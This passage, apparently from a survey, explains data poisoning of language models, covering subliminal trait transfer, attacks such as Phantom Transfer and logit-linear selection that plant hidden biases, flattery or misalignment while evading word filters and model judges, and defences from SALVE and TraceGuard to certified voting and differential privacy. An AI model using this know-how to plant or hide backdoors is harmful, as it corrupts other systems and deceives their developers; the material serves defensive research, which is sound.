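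The effect depends on more than which numbers appear. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys it. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning. The trait can be harmful, such as misaligned behaviour.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the student and teacher start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some trait. If the student then takes a small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever inputs the teacher was given to produce those outputs.

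A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Both weights start at zero. The model gives owls a score of 2*a* + *b* when someone asks for its favourite animal, and gives the number 7 a score of *a* − *b* when someone asks for a random number.

A developer trains the teacher to prefer owls. The owl score rises fastest if *a* increases twice as much as *b*, so a small step takes the weights to (0.2, 0.1). The owl score is now 0.5. The score for 7 has also risen, from 0 to 0.1, although nobody trained the teacher on numbers.

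The student starts from (0, 0) and learns only to match the teacher's score for 7. The most direct way is to raise *a* and lower *b* equally, which takes it to (0.05, −0.05). Its score for 7 is now 0.1, which matches the teacher's. Its owl score has also risen, from 0 to 0.05, even though *b* moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

The student's owl score would rise even if the teacher's owl training lowered the score for 7. Suppose the score for 7 were *a* − 3*b*. The teacher's training would lower it to −0.1, and matching that would take the student to (−0.01, 0.03), raising its owl score by 0.01. The connection between owls and sevens affects the result twice, first when the owl training changes the number score and again when the number training changes the owl score. A negative connection therefore still raises the owl score, just as the square of a negative number is positive.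 If the score for 7 were *a* − 2*b*, the teacher's training wouldn't change it, so matching it wouldn't change the student.

The general proof has the same structure. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix showing how each output on some input changes with each weight.

1. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ.
2. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate.
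3. The overlap between this step and the teacher's move is Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative.

If the teacher's move was a gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged to first order. The input enters the argument only through *J*, so the training data can be about anything.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The shared starting point matters because it gives both models the same *J*. Suppose a different student, also starting from zero, has the same owl score but gives 7 a score of *b* − *a*. To match the teacher's 0.1, it would move to (−0.05, 0.05), lowering its owl score by 0.05, even though the same data raises the first student's owl score. In a real network, *J* depends on the weights, so even two models with the same design can respond differently if they start from different weights.

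Experiments mostly agree with the theorem. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, recounts that data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. However, the theorem doesn't rule out transfer when the starting points differ; it just doesn't guarantee it, and the Phantom Transfer attack works across several model families.

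The theorem also assumes tiny steps, while real training takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the pull persists over many steps. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the first ten. The student started with the same random weights and learned to copy only the three spare outputs, using only images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

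Learning to copy the spare outputs pulled the student weakly but persistently toward recognizing digits. The direction that improved copying also improved digit recognition on 78% of training steps, although on average it was almost at right angles to the direction for learning digits. When the researchers removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

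How much of a trait passes from teacher to student depends on the setup. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with few spare outputs passes on less, and that random noise transfers the trait better than real images because it activates more of the network. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point, its outputs carry a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

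Language-model students also imitate their teacher less directly. They train on words sampled from the teacher, not on its full list of probabilities, and researchers filter those words first. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a hidden direction from noisy measurements, and notes that experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples.

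Transfer also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Removing the system prompt at test time also weakened the effect, reducing the wolf preference from 50.4% to 12.9%.

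Developers shouldn't rely on this fragility. Training all the weights may still pass on the trait with a different learning rate or more than 10,000 examples. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took two Llama models that had barely responded to such data and got them to acquire the traits, either by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt or by training only the table that turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that has no effect under one training recipe may therefore pass on a trait under another.

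### Many weak correlations

The theorem doesn't explain how large the effect will be, or why a list of numbers should have any connection with owls. An early idea was that particular tokens become linked. In Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, for example, raising the probability of either "owl" or "087" also raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues later excluded such tokens and still found transfer. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that the signal is similarly concentrated. For owls, the five most informative tokens in a sequence carry about 67% of it on average.

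Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation, called log-linearity. They suppose that a model's probability of giving response *r* to prompt *p* under system prompt *s* roughly follows

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ ψ(*p*, *r*) · φ(*s*)

where φ(*s*) and ψ(*p*, *r*) are vectors of perhaps 10,000 numbers each. One vector describes the system prompt, the other describes the prompt and response, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives the log-probability.

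Switching from an empty system prompt to "You really love owls" then adds a fixed vector, *v* = φ(*s*) − φ(empty), which changes the log-probability of any response by about ψ(*p*, *r*) · *v*. This change is large for "I love owls" and tiny for a list of numbers, but rarely exactly zero. For numbers written under the owl prompt, the average change must be zero or more, because samples from a distribution have, on average, at least as high a log-probability under that distribution as under any other.

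In their lecture notes on this work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain how such changes add up. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the ψ vectors roughly fixed and mainly moves φ(empty), the model's default state, in the direction of the sum of the training examples' vectors. If enough examples lean slightly towards *v*, the default state also moves towards *v*, and the model behaves as if it had the owl prompt.

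Suppose each example pushes the model towards preferring owls by 0.01 on average, with random variation of about 1 in either direction, so inspecting examples one at a time would reveal almost nothing. After 100 examples, the expected push is 1 and the typical random drift is 10, which hides the preference. After a million, the expected push is 10,000, ten times the typical drift of 1,000.

### Choosing the data instead of writing it

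If this account is right, an attacker doesn't need a teacher to write anything, because ordinary datasets should already contain many examples that slightly favour any given trait. The attacker can select those. Aden-Ali and colleagues do this with preference data. Their method, logit-linear selection, measures how much the system prompt increases the teacher's preference for the better response in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase.

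*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers scored a standard preference dataset with one model and kept the top-scoring 10%. They then removed examples directly related to the trait and fine-tuned student models on the rest. In one test, the trait was answering in a foreign language, and the training data was entirely in English. In another, a student model warned about "the elephant in the bushes" when asked for budgeting advice.

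The accompanying theorem shows that training the student on the selected pairs with direct preference optimisation changes how strongly it prefers the better response in each pair, relative to the original model, and that these changes correlate by at least a fixed amount with those the system prompt would have caused. The theorem assumes that log-linearity approximately holds, that the response vectors stay fixed and satisfy some mild conditions, that training nearly minimises its loss, and that the scoring model is close to the student's starting model.

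Log-linearity also predicts transfer across model families if different models have similar ψ vectors. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes the two models are close, but experiments support it. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for either flattery or misalignment. Training on them strengthened the chosen trait in four unrelated models, including Llama and Qwen, compared with training on random pairs.

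Measurements on several language models fit log-linearity well, but the Stanford slides note that a transformer doesn't have to have this structure, and they leave open whether it is the cause of subliminal effects.

### One direction inside the network

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the model's internal activity. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to this activity to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed a vector for each trait by averaging the difference between the teacher's activity with the trait's system prompt and its activity with a neutral prompt.

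They then tested whether the vector caused the transfer. When they removed it from the teacher but kept the system prompt, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they dropped the system prompt and added only the vector, the numbers passed the preference on. Training also shifted the student's activity in a closely matching direction, while training on a neutral teacher's numbers hardly did. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

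This account helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers compared how well the vector worked when added directly to the model with how strongly a student acquired the preference. The two were closely related in Qwen. The vectors for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) never produced the preference, and none of those preferences transferred. Students also learned to imitate random steering vectors, which had no recognisable trait to pass on.

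The pull in each training step was again small. The theorem is about plain gradient steps, but Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to pass on the preference in language models because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. The preference was passed on when they used Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight. They also acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

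### Do the two accounts agree?

The log-linearity and steering accounts both treat a system prompt as adding a fixed vector and fine-tuning as learning a similar one. The vector concerns the probabilities of whole responses in the first account and activity inside the network in the second. The two accounts could describe the same thing at different levels, but nobody has shown that they are equivalent.

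The two accounts seem to conflict over transfer between models. Log-linearity predicts transfer wherever models have similar response vectors, while Blank and colleagues set out to explain why it fails. They found that steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. They propose that a steering vector has two kinds of effect. Some are meaningful, such as mentioning owls more often, and different models may share them. Others are quirks of one model, such as a slight preference for certain digits. Filtering a list of numbers removes the meaningful effects and leaves only the quirks, which another model can't use.

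That could reconcile the accounts, because preference data is ordinary language and may keep subtle differences in meaning even after filtering. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found that teachers given a steering vector produced much less effective poison than teachers given a system prompt, which is hard to explain if the vector accounts for most of the transfer. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* also warns that researchers may favour linear explanations because linear effects are the easiest to find.

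### What this means for a filter

The same file of numbers can change one model's preferences and leave another's unchanged, so whether it is harmful depends partly on the model that trains on it. A filter that checks only what the text means can't account for this, so it may classify the meaning of every example correctly and still pass a harmful file.

Using such number data as poison would still be difficult. The attacker needs a teacher that shares the student's starting weights, which is easy if the developer is fine-tuning a public model but hard if the weights are secret. In the main experiments, the student also trained only on the teacher's text, whereas a real attacker would usually control only a small part of the data. Logit-linear selection does not require shared weights, but the attacker has to influence which examples the developer uses.

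None of these results proves that every filter must fail. The theorem describes how a student's weights move and doesn't limit what a detector can find. If a teacher's numbers had exactly the same distribution with and without the owl prompt, a student couldn't learn the preference from them. Since students do learn it, the two distributions must differ, even if the total variation distance for a single example is tiny.

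Hu and colleagues exploit this difference. They prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data, the system prompt that produced the teacher's text makes that text at least as probable as any other prompt does, and that under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well. A defender can therefore search for the prompt that best explains a dataset. Their method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that works well in place of a system prompt. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

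On number data for four animals, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. One of those methods, which had GPT-5.4-mini read examples and propose prompts, produced only generic descriptions such as "a strict numeric puzzle solver". SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had failed to change the student. It often worked on preference data chosen by logit-linear selection, even when it used a different model from the one used to select the data.

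SALVE describes what a model would learn from a dataset as a whole. A developer who found out that training on a file of numbers would make a model favor owls could reject the file, but wouldn't know which examples to remove.

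## How much poison do actual filters catch?

In published tests, filters have caught from almost none of the poison to all of it. They catch the most when the poison contains something that clean data lacks, such as a nonsense word or broken grammar, and the least when every poisoned example looks like an ordinary one.

### Poison that stands out

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried two common kinds of filter on older attacks before testing their own attack. The first compares how often each word occurs in the suspect file and in a reference file, then removes every example containing a word that is far more common in the suspect file. The second uses a language model as a judge. The model reads up to 1,000 examples, describes anything that looks like poisoning, and then checks each example in the file against that description.

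Both filters caught all of the poison in a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The word filter raised no false alarms. The judge also removed 6% of the examples without the trigger, but those examples were misaligned, so a developer might want them removed.

The researchers also tested informed versions of both filters. The judge received a description of the attack and its target, and the word filter received a clean version of the same data for comparison. On a dataset that leads models to adopt Hitler's persona, both informed filters caught all the poison. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the informed judge again caught all of it, but the informed word filter caught none.

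An ordinary quality filter can be enough to catch poison that the attacker hasn't tried to disguise. Bouaziz and colleagues created poison that lets a dataset's owner check whether someone trained a model on it. When they ran a standard quality classifier on their poisoned texts, which read like jumbled words, it rated every one as low quality. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but they give weaker evidence for this. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison and no figure for ordinary text.

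Developers' existing pipelines also remove some poison, even though they aren't designed to detect it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested two public pipelines on text from tools that website owners use to feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers. The DCLM pipeline removed all the output of one tool, Iocaine. A check of the text's language removed 93.9%, and simple rules about features such as length and symbols removed the rest. The pipeline's learned quality classifier would have kept 89.7% of Iocaine's text.

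The FineWeb pipeline kept 27 of 158 documents from another project, Poison Fountain. Of those 27, 23 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share. Removing near-duplicate documents, another standard step, had no effect on the planted web comments that Graf and colleagues studied.

### Poison that resembles ordinary examples

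Filters do much worse when poisoned examples are fluent and relevant. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* studies an attack that makes a model reveal questions other people contributed to its training data. The filters had to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, all about mathematics.

The best result came from an anomaly detector that learns what normal text looks like. When run only on the responses, it caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of what it flagged was poisoned, which gives an F1 score of 0.378 (1 is perfect). The same detector caught 14% of the poison when run on questions and responses together, and none when run only on questions.

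A different detector caught 40% of the poison, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Poison made up about 2% of the whole file, so flagging the same number of examples at random would have worked as well. A language-model judge caught 4% and also did no better than chance. It assessed each example for relevance, responsiveness, safety and respect for privacy, and the poisoned examples had no obvious fault on any of these.

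Even the best detector would probably not have stopped the attack. It would have missed about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples, and 50 were enough in the experiments. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.8% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% with none.

Another approach filters examples by the model's loss (its prediction error). If models learn ordinary tasks faster than poison, the poisoned examples should have a higher loss early in training, and the developer can drop them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested this on an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or subject. The dataset had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned.

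Dropping the half of the file with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would remove. The developer would have lost 5,000 examples, and poison would still have made up about 1% of the remaining file. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poison was easy to learn because safety training had already taught the model how to refuse. The filter's assumption that poison has high loss therefore fails when an attacker extends a behaviour the model already has.

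### Phantom Transfer

The Phantom Transfer attack gives a model a hidden bias in favor of a chosen subject through fine-tuning data that seem only to teach it to answer briefly. It is related to subliminal learning, but it also works between unrelated models.

Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on data favouring Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They asked each model for its favourite religion, president, leader or country in 50 wordings. Models trained on the data used to test the filters named the target 51% of the time on average. Models trained on clean versions of the data almost never did.

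The table shows the share of the poison that each filter caught.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Informed word filter | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Informed judge | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

Even these figures overstate how well the filters worked. On the clean version of the data, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the ordinary judge flagged 7.8%, so the judge removed more of the clean file than of any poisoned one. The word filter mostly reacted to things like code formatting. The informed judge did flag examples related to the target, but there were few of them.

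Filtering made little difference to the trained models. After the informed judge removed every example it flagged, the models still named the target 48% of the time on average. Removing a random 10% of the examples gave 56%, which is higher than with no filter, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Having another language model paraphrase every answer in the file worked better, reducing the average to 36%, but the effect varied widely. In GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut mentions of Reagan from 76% to 24%, while the informed judge cut them only to 68%. In the same model, paraphrasing raised mentions of the United Kingdom from 46% to 52%, while the informed judge cut them to 32%.

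In the test most favorable to the defender, the researchers trained a classifier on 12,000 poisoned examples for each of the four targets and 12,000 clean examples. It sorted new examples into these five categories with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, so the poison is not identical to clean data.

That difference was enough to stop one of the four attacks. After the classifier filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini named Stalin 0% of the time, down from 65%. But it still named Catholicism 34% of the time, Reagan 56% and the United Kingdom 36%. And a real defender would rarely have thousands of labelled examples from the attack.

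Four filters that look for unusual patterns in a network's internal representations, including Tran and colleagues' spectral method, also failed. Attack success rates remained between 30% and 82%. Every example in these files was poisoned, so the filters had no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones.

Spectral filters also have a more general weakness. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* analyses kernel ridge regression, a simpler method that serves as an exact model of very wide neural networks. It proves that clustered dirty-label poison usually leaves a spike in the trained model's curvature, which measures how sharply the model responds to changes in its input. The spike grows with the square of the attack's effectiveness, so stronger attacks should be easier to detect. But with nonlinear kernels, the poison can stay effective while the spike shrinks to nothing, and then no spectral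 filter can detect it. The proof does not show that this poison would escape other kinds of filter.

### How far the result reaches

Wholly poisoned files are an unusually hard test for a filter, because removing 90% of the examples would still leave a file that was 100% poison. That matters for Phantom Transfer, whose strength, unlike that of the 250-document backdoor, depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. The attack was about as strong with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. A developer with enough trusted clean data could therefore weaken the attack by adding it.

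An attacker might supply a whole fine-tuning dataset, for instance by publishing a useful collection of short answers. Controlling a large share of a web-scale pretraining set would be much harder. Draganov and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that used a trigger and left half of the examples clean. That version also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, so the attack doesn't require every example to be poisoned.

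An attack's success also depends on the subject it promotes. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make three sizes of Gemma-3 favour each of 30 public figures. The rate at which the model named the chosen person rose by at least 20 percentage points for four of the 30 in the smallest model, six in the middle one and eight in the largest. The attack worked well for Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela in all three models, but had no effect for Pablo Picasso or Angela Merkel in any of them.

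All the main tests planted a liking for something, so they don't show whether the same approach could, for example, make a model write insecure code. The data also consisted of very short answers, which suit some products but not most assistants. Running each combination several times would have cost too much, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

The poison may also have lowered the model's general performance, a side effect that a developer could notice. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on the clean version of the data, and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. A developer wouldn't normally have the clean version for comparison, but a drop this large might make them recheck the data.

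Nobody has formally tested whether people could spot the poison. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, and many are as plain as a temperature conversion or the name of a novelist. But someone who read hundreds of answers side by side might notice a pattern that a judge looking at one example at a time would miss.

Draganov and colleagues changed their paper's subtitle from "Data-level Defences are Insufficient Against Data Poisoning" to "Data Poisoning can Survive Data-Level Defences", which fits the evidence better. The original could be read as covering all such defences, but the experiments show only that an attack survived the ones tested. The same filters had caught every example in several older attacks, and the trained classifier had stopped one of the new ones. SALVE, which searches for the prompt that best explains a whole dataset, was not tested.

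### Looking at examples together

Most of these filters check each example separately. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that examples that look harmless individually can together teach a model harmful behaviour.

Knowing the attack can make up for this. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks of this kind with harmless questions and gave a judge an exact description of how the attacks worked. The judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples in each and kept all 1,035 clean ones. A developer who doesn't know the attack has to look for signs that a group of examples is coordinated.

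*TraceGuard* does this for pairs of images and text. It starts from the idea that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another. This may leave traces in the dataset, such as a phrase that recurs beside very different pictures. The filter works in four steps:

1. Use existing image and text models to find each example's nearest neighbours, meaning the examples with the most similar pictures and the most similar text.
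2. Compute six measures of suspicion. Some check whether examples with similar pictures also have similar text, and others look for repeated phrases.
3. Combine these measures into five rankings and look for examples near the top of several.
4. Choose how many to remove from how sharply the suspicious group differs from the rest, then refine the group using shared phrases or sudden drops in the scores.

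TraceGuard doesn't require the developer to know the attack or the amount of poison, or to train the final model first. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The rival with the highest detection rate caught an average of 46.9% of the poison and removed 23% of the clean data. In models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups, although in one of those it had been close to zero before filtering.

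A high detection rate didn't always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. A separate test of that attack confirmed that the missed examples were responsible. Removing only the poison that TraceGuard had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left less than 2%.

The filter was also less reliable against attackers who knew how it worked. When they varied the wording of their poison, it still caught all of the poison in two of the attacks tested. In a third, its detection rate fell to 13%, and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Changing both images and wording cut the detection rate for another attack to 1%, but it also cut that attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. Some attackers have to choose between hiding the poison and making it work, as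 expected from TraceGuard's starting idea, but others can hide most of their poison and still sometimes succeed.

Small amounts of poison were a more serious problem. When the researchers varied the poisoned share of one dataset, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four levels they tried below 5%. By comparison, 250 documents would make up about 0.0001% of Olmo 3's midtraining set. The filter also removed 5–10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of the data in one that combined several clean sources. Five of its six measures compare images with text, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to a language model's training data.

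## Which defences come with mathematical guarantees?

The filters that caught every poisoned example from several older attacks missed nearly all of those from Phantom Transfer, and nothing in the earlier tests suggested they would. Some defences come with a proof that covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. These defences don't try to find the poison, so theorems about undetectable poison don't rule them out. But each proof relies on some other assumption, and the defences can have significant drawbacks.

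### Training many models and taking a vote

The film magazine's median star rating withstood the attack because each planted rating could shift it only slightly. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a similar idea to whole models. Like the method of Hanneke and colleagues, it trains a separate model on each part of the data and takes a vote. A fixed formula (a hash) assigns each example to a part based only on the example's own content.

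The hash prevents a planted review from moving an honest review to another part. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same model. An inserted example therefore changes only one part and the model trained on it, so it changes at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a review, and 650 call it favourable while 350 call it unfavourable. A planted example can change at most one vote, which cuts the lead of 300 by two. The attacker needs 150 planted examples to force a tie, so the answer is safe against about 150, a number called its certificate. In general, an answer is safe against a number of insertions or deletions equal to about half its lead. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different part of the training data.

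The magazine can compute certificates from a file that already contains poison. If the prankster planted 100 reviews and an answer has a certificate of 149, deleting those 100 wouldn't change the answer. Clean data would therefore have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

The same reasoning covers an input that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires a trigger that does not work without poisoned training data. The magazine also has to count the votes on each review it receives, because a large certificate for an ordinary review guarantees nothing about a review with a trigger.

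### What it takes to survive 250 documents

A simple backdoor could be planted in every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents. To withstand that many, a defence that takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data needs the winning answer to lead by about 500 votes. Even if the models always agree, the developer needs at least 500 of them, and each trains on at most 0.2% of the data on average.

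Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among 500 models would give each model about 12 billion tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with about 600 million parameters. Training needn't cost more, because each document still goes to only one model. But the developer would have 500 small models instead of one with 32 billion parameters, and would have to run all of them to produce each word.

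This is a bigger problem for tasks that need more data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against the insertion or deletion of more than 500 training images. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are harder to classify, the same guarantee covered only nine. In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, as few as 250 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor.

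*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no method trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Voting reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, if its models learn from as few examples as possible.

Any certificate, whatever method produces it, also limits what a model can learn from unpoisoned documents. If an answer stays the same when any 250 documents are removed, it can't depend on a fact that appears in only 250 documents. An answer about an obscure mathematician's birthplace could therefore never have a certificate that large, even if every page that mentions the birthplace is accurate.

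Questions that divide honest writers also get small certificates. If the million documents about the film studio, including the publicist's 10,000 planted ones, were split among 500 models that each reported the majority view in their own part, about 336 models would praise the studio and 164 wouldn't. The publicist's view would still win the vote, but the certificate would cover only about 86 planted documents, far too few to rule out that the 10,000 changed the result.

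The theorem of Pichler and colleagues does not apply to voting, because voting does not require detecting whether the data contain poison. The developer must instead assume that the data contain fewer poisoned examples than the certificate allows, an assumption that is hard to justify for data from the open web.

### Getting more from each vote

The standard certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one poisoned example can make a model vote however the attacker likes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models agree, and each would keep its answer if an attacker changed any 40 of its training labels. To force a tie, the attacker must change the votes of five models, which takes at least 41 labels per model, or 205 in total. The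 standard calculation would assume that five labels are enough.

The improvement is largest when there are few parts, and the paper questions whether a developer needs to train a huge number of models. However, its exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of classifier. The calculation also covers only attackers who change labels, and pretraining text has no separate labels.

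Levine and Feizi likewise get stronger guarantees when only the labels might be poisoned. Each model can then learn from all the pictures but use the labels from only its own part of the data. With this method, at least half of the CIFAR-10 answers could withstand over 300 changes, up from nine.

### Votes on words

Text is harder to certify than a yes-or-no answer because a change to one word affects every word after it, and there are too many possible responses to treat each as a separate candidate. Many changes to a response are also harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish two guarantees in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Stability means that poisoned data can't change the output at all, and validity means that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

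Suppose 500 models vote on the next word in some cleaning advice. "Water" gets 300 votes, "soap" gets 190 and "ammonia", which would be dangerous here, gets 10. About 55 poisoned examples could bring "soap" level with "water", so the choice isn't very stable. For "ammonia" to win, it has to overtake both words, which takes at least 158 poisoned examples. The attacker does this by taking votes from "water" until it is level with "soap", then from both equally. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this minimum.

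One defence fine-tunes copies of a model on separate parts of the data and has them vote on the output. In a test on an agent that chooses which software tool to call, 50,000 fine-tuning examples were split into 500 parts of 100, and a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to get a different valid tool call, which is about the most that 500 votes can guarantee. Training and deploying the models took under two hours on one graphics processor.

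The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. But running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. A developer could avoid the delay by running them all at once on much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

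Guarantees for longer responses were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of a set of human preferences and had them vote on every token. With the basic voting rule, the guaranteed part of a response averaged about six tokens against one changed example and at most half a token against nine. Guarantees against a specific harmful response held for 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and eight or nine tokens against nine changed examples. Models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but small differences in wording then split the vote.

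Voting helped even where the proof no longer applied. When 10% of the preference data was poison meant to make models mention names such as Tesla, single models mentioned them in up to 49% of responses, compared with less than 6% for the groups of 20.

These certificates cover only data added after pretraining. The 500 agents started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote. Certifying the pretraining data would mean pretraining each agent separately.

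### Limiting the influence of every example

Differential privacy offers a different guarantee and needs only one model. Its original purpose is to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A training method *A* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one example and any set *S* of possible models,

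Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. When ε and δ are small, one training example can hardly change the probability of any outcome.

To see how this limits poison, let *S* be all the models that contain the attacker's backdoor, and take δ = 0 for simplicity. If clean data produces such a model with probability *p*, adding one poisoned example raises the probability to at most exp(ε)*p*. A second example multiplies the limit by exp(ε) again. With *k* poisoned examples, the probability is at most

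exp(*k*ε) · *p*

The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, since the argument works for any *S*. But the protection weakens exponentially as the attacker adds examples:

| Poisoned examples | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.6 | 3.3 million |
| 10 | 1.04 | 2.7 | 10¹³ |
| 250 | 2.7 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10³²⁵ |

Suppose ε = 0.1 and clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor by accident. Ten poisoned examples raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. With 250, the formula gives a limit of about 72,000, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The attack may still fail, but the theorem no longer limits its chance of success. If δ is above zero, it adds a term to the limit that also grows with the number of poisoned examples.

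Limiting the factor to 2.7 against 250 examples requires ε = 0.004. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that published work on private language models has used values of 3 or more. They apply the same calculation to privacy and find that if someone repeats a secret five times and ε is 3, the simple guarantee allows a factor of over 3 million.

The definition can also protect against whole contributors instead of single examples. A dishonest contributor who supplies 250 documents then counts once instead of 250 times. This helps only if the developer knows who contributed each document, and it fails if the attacker can open 250 accounts.

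### What privacy costs

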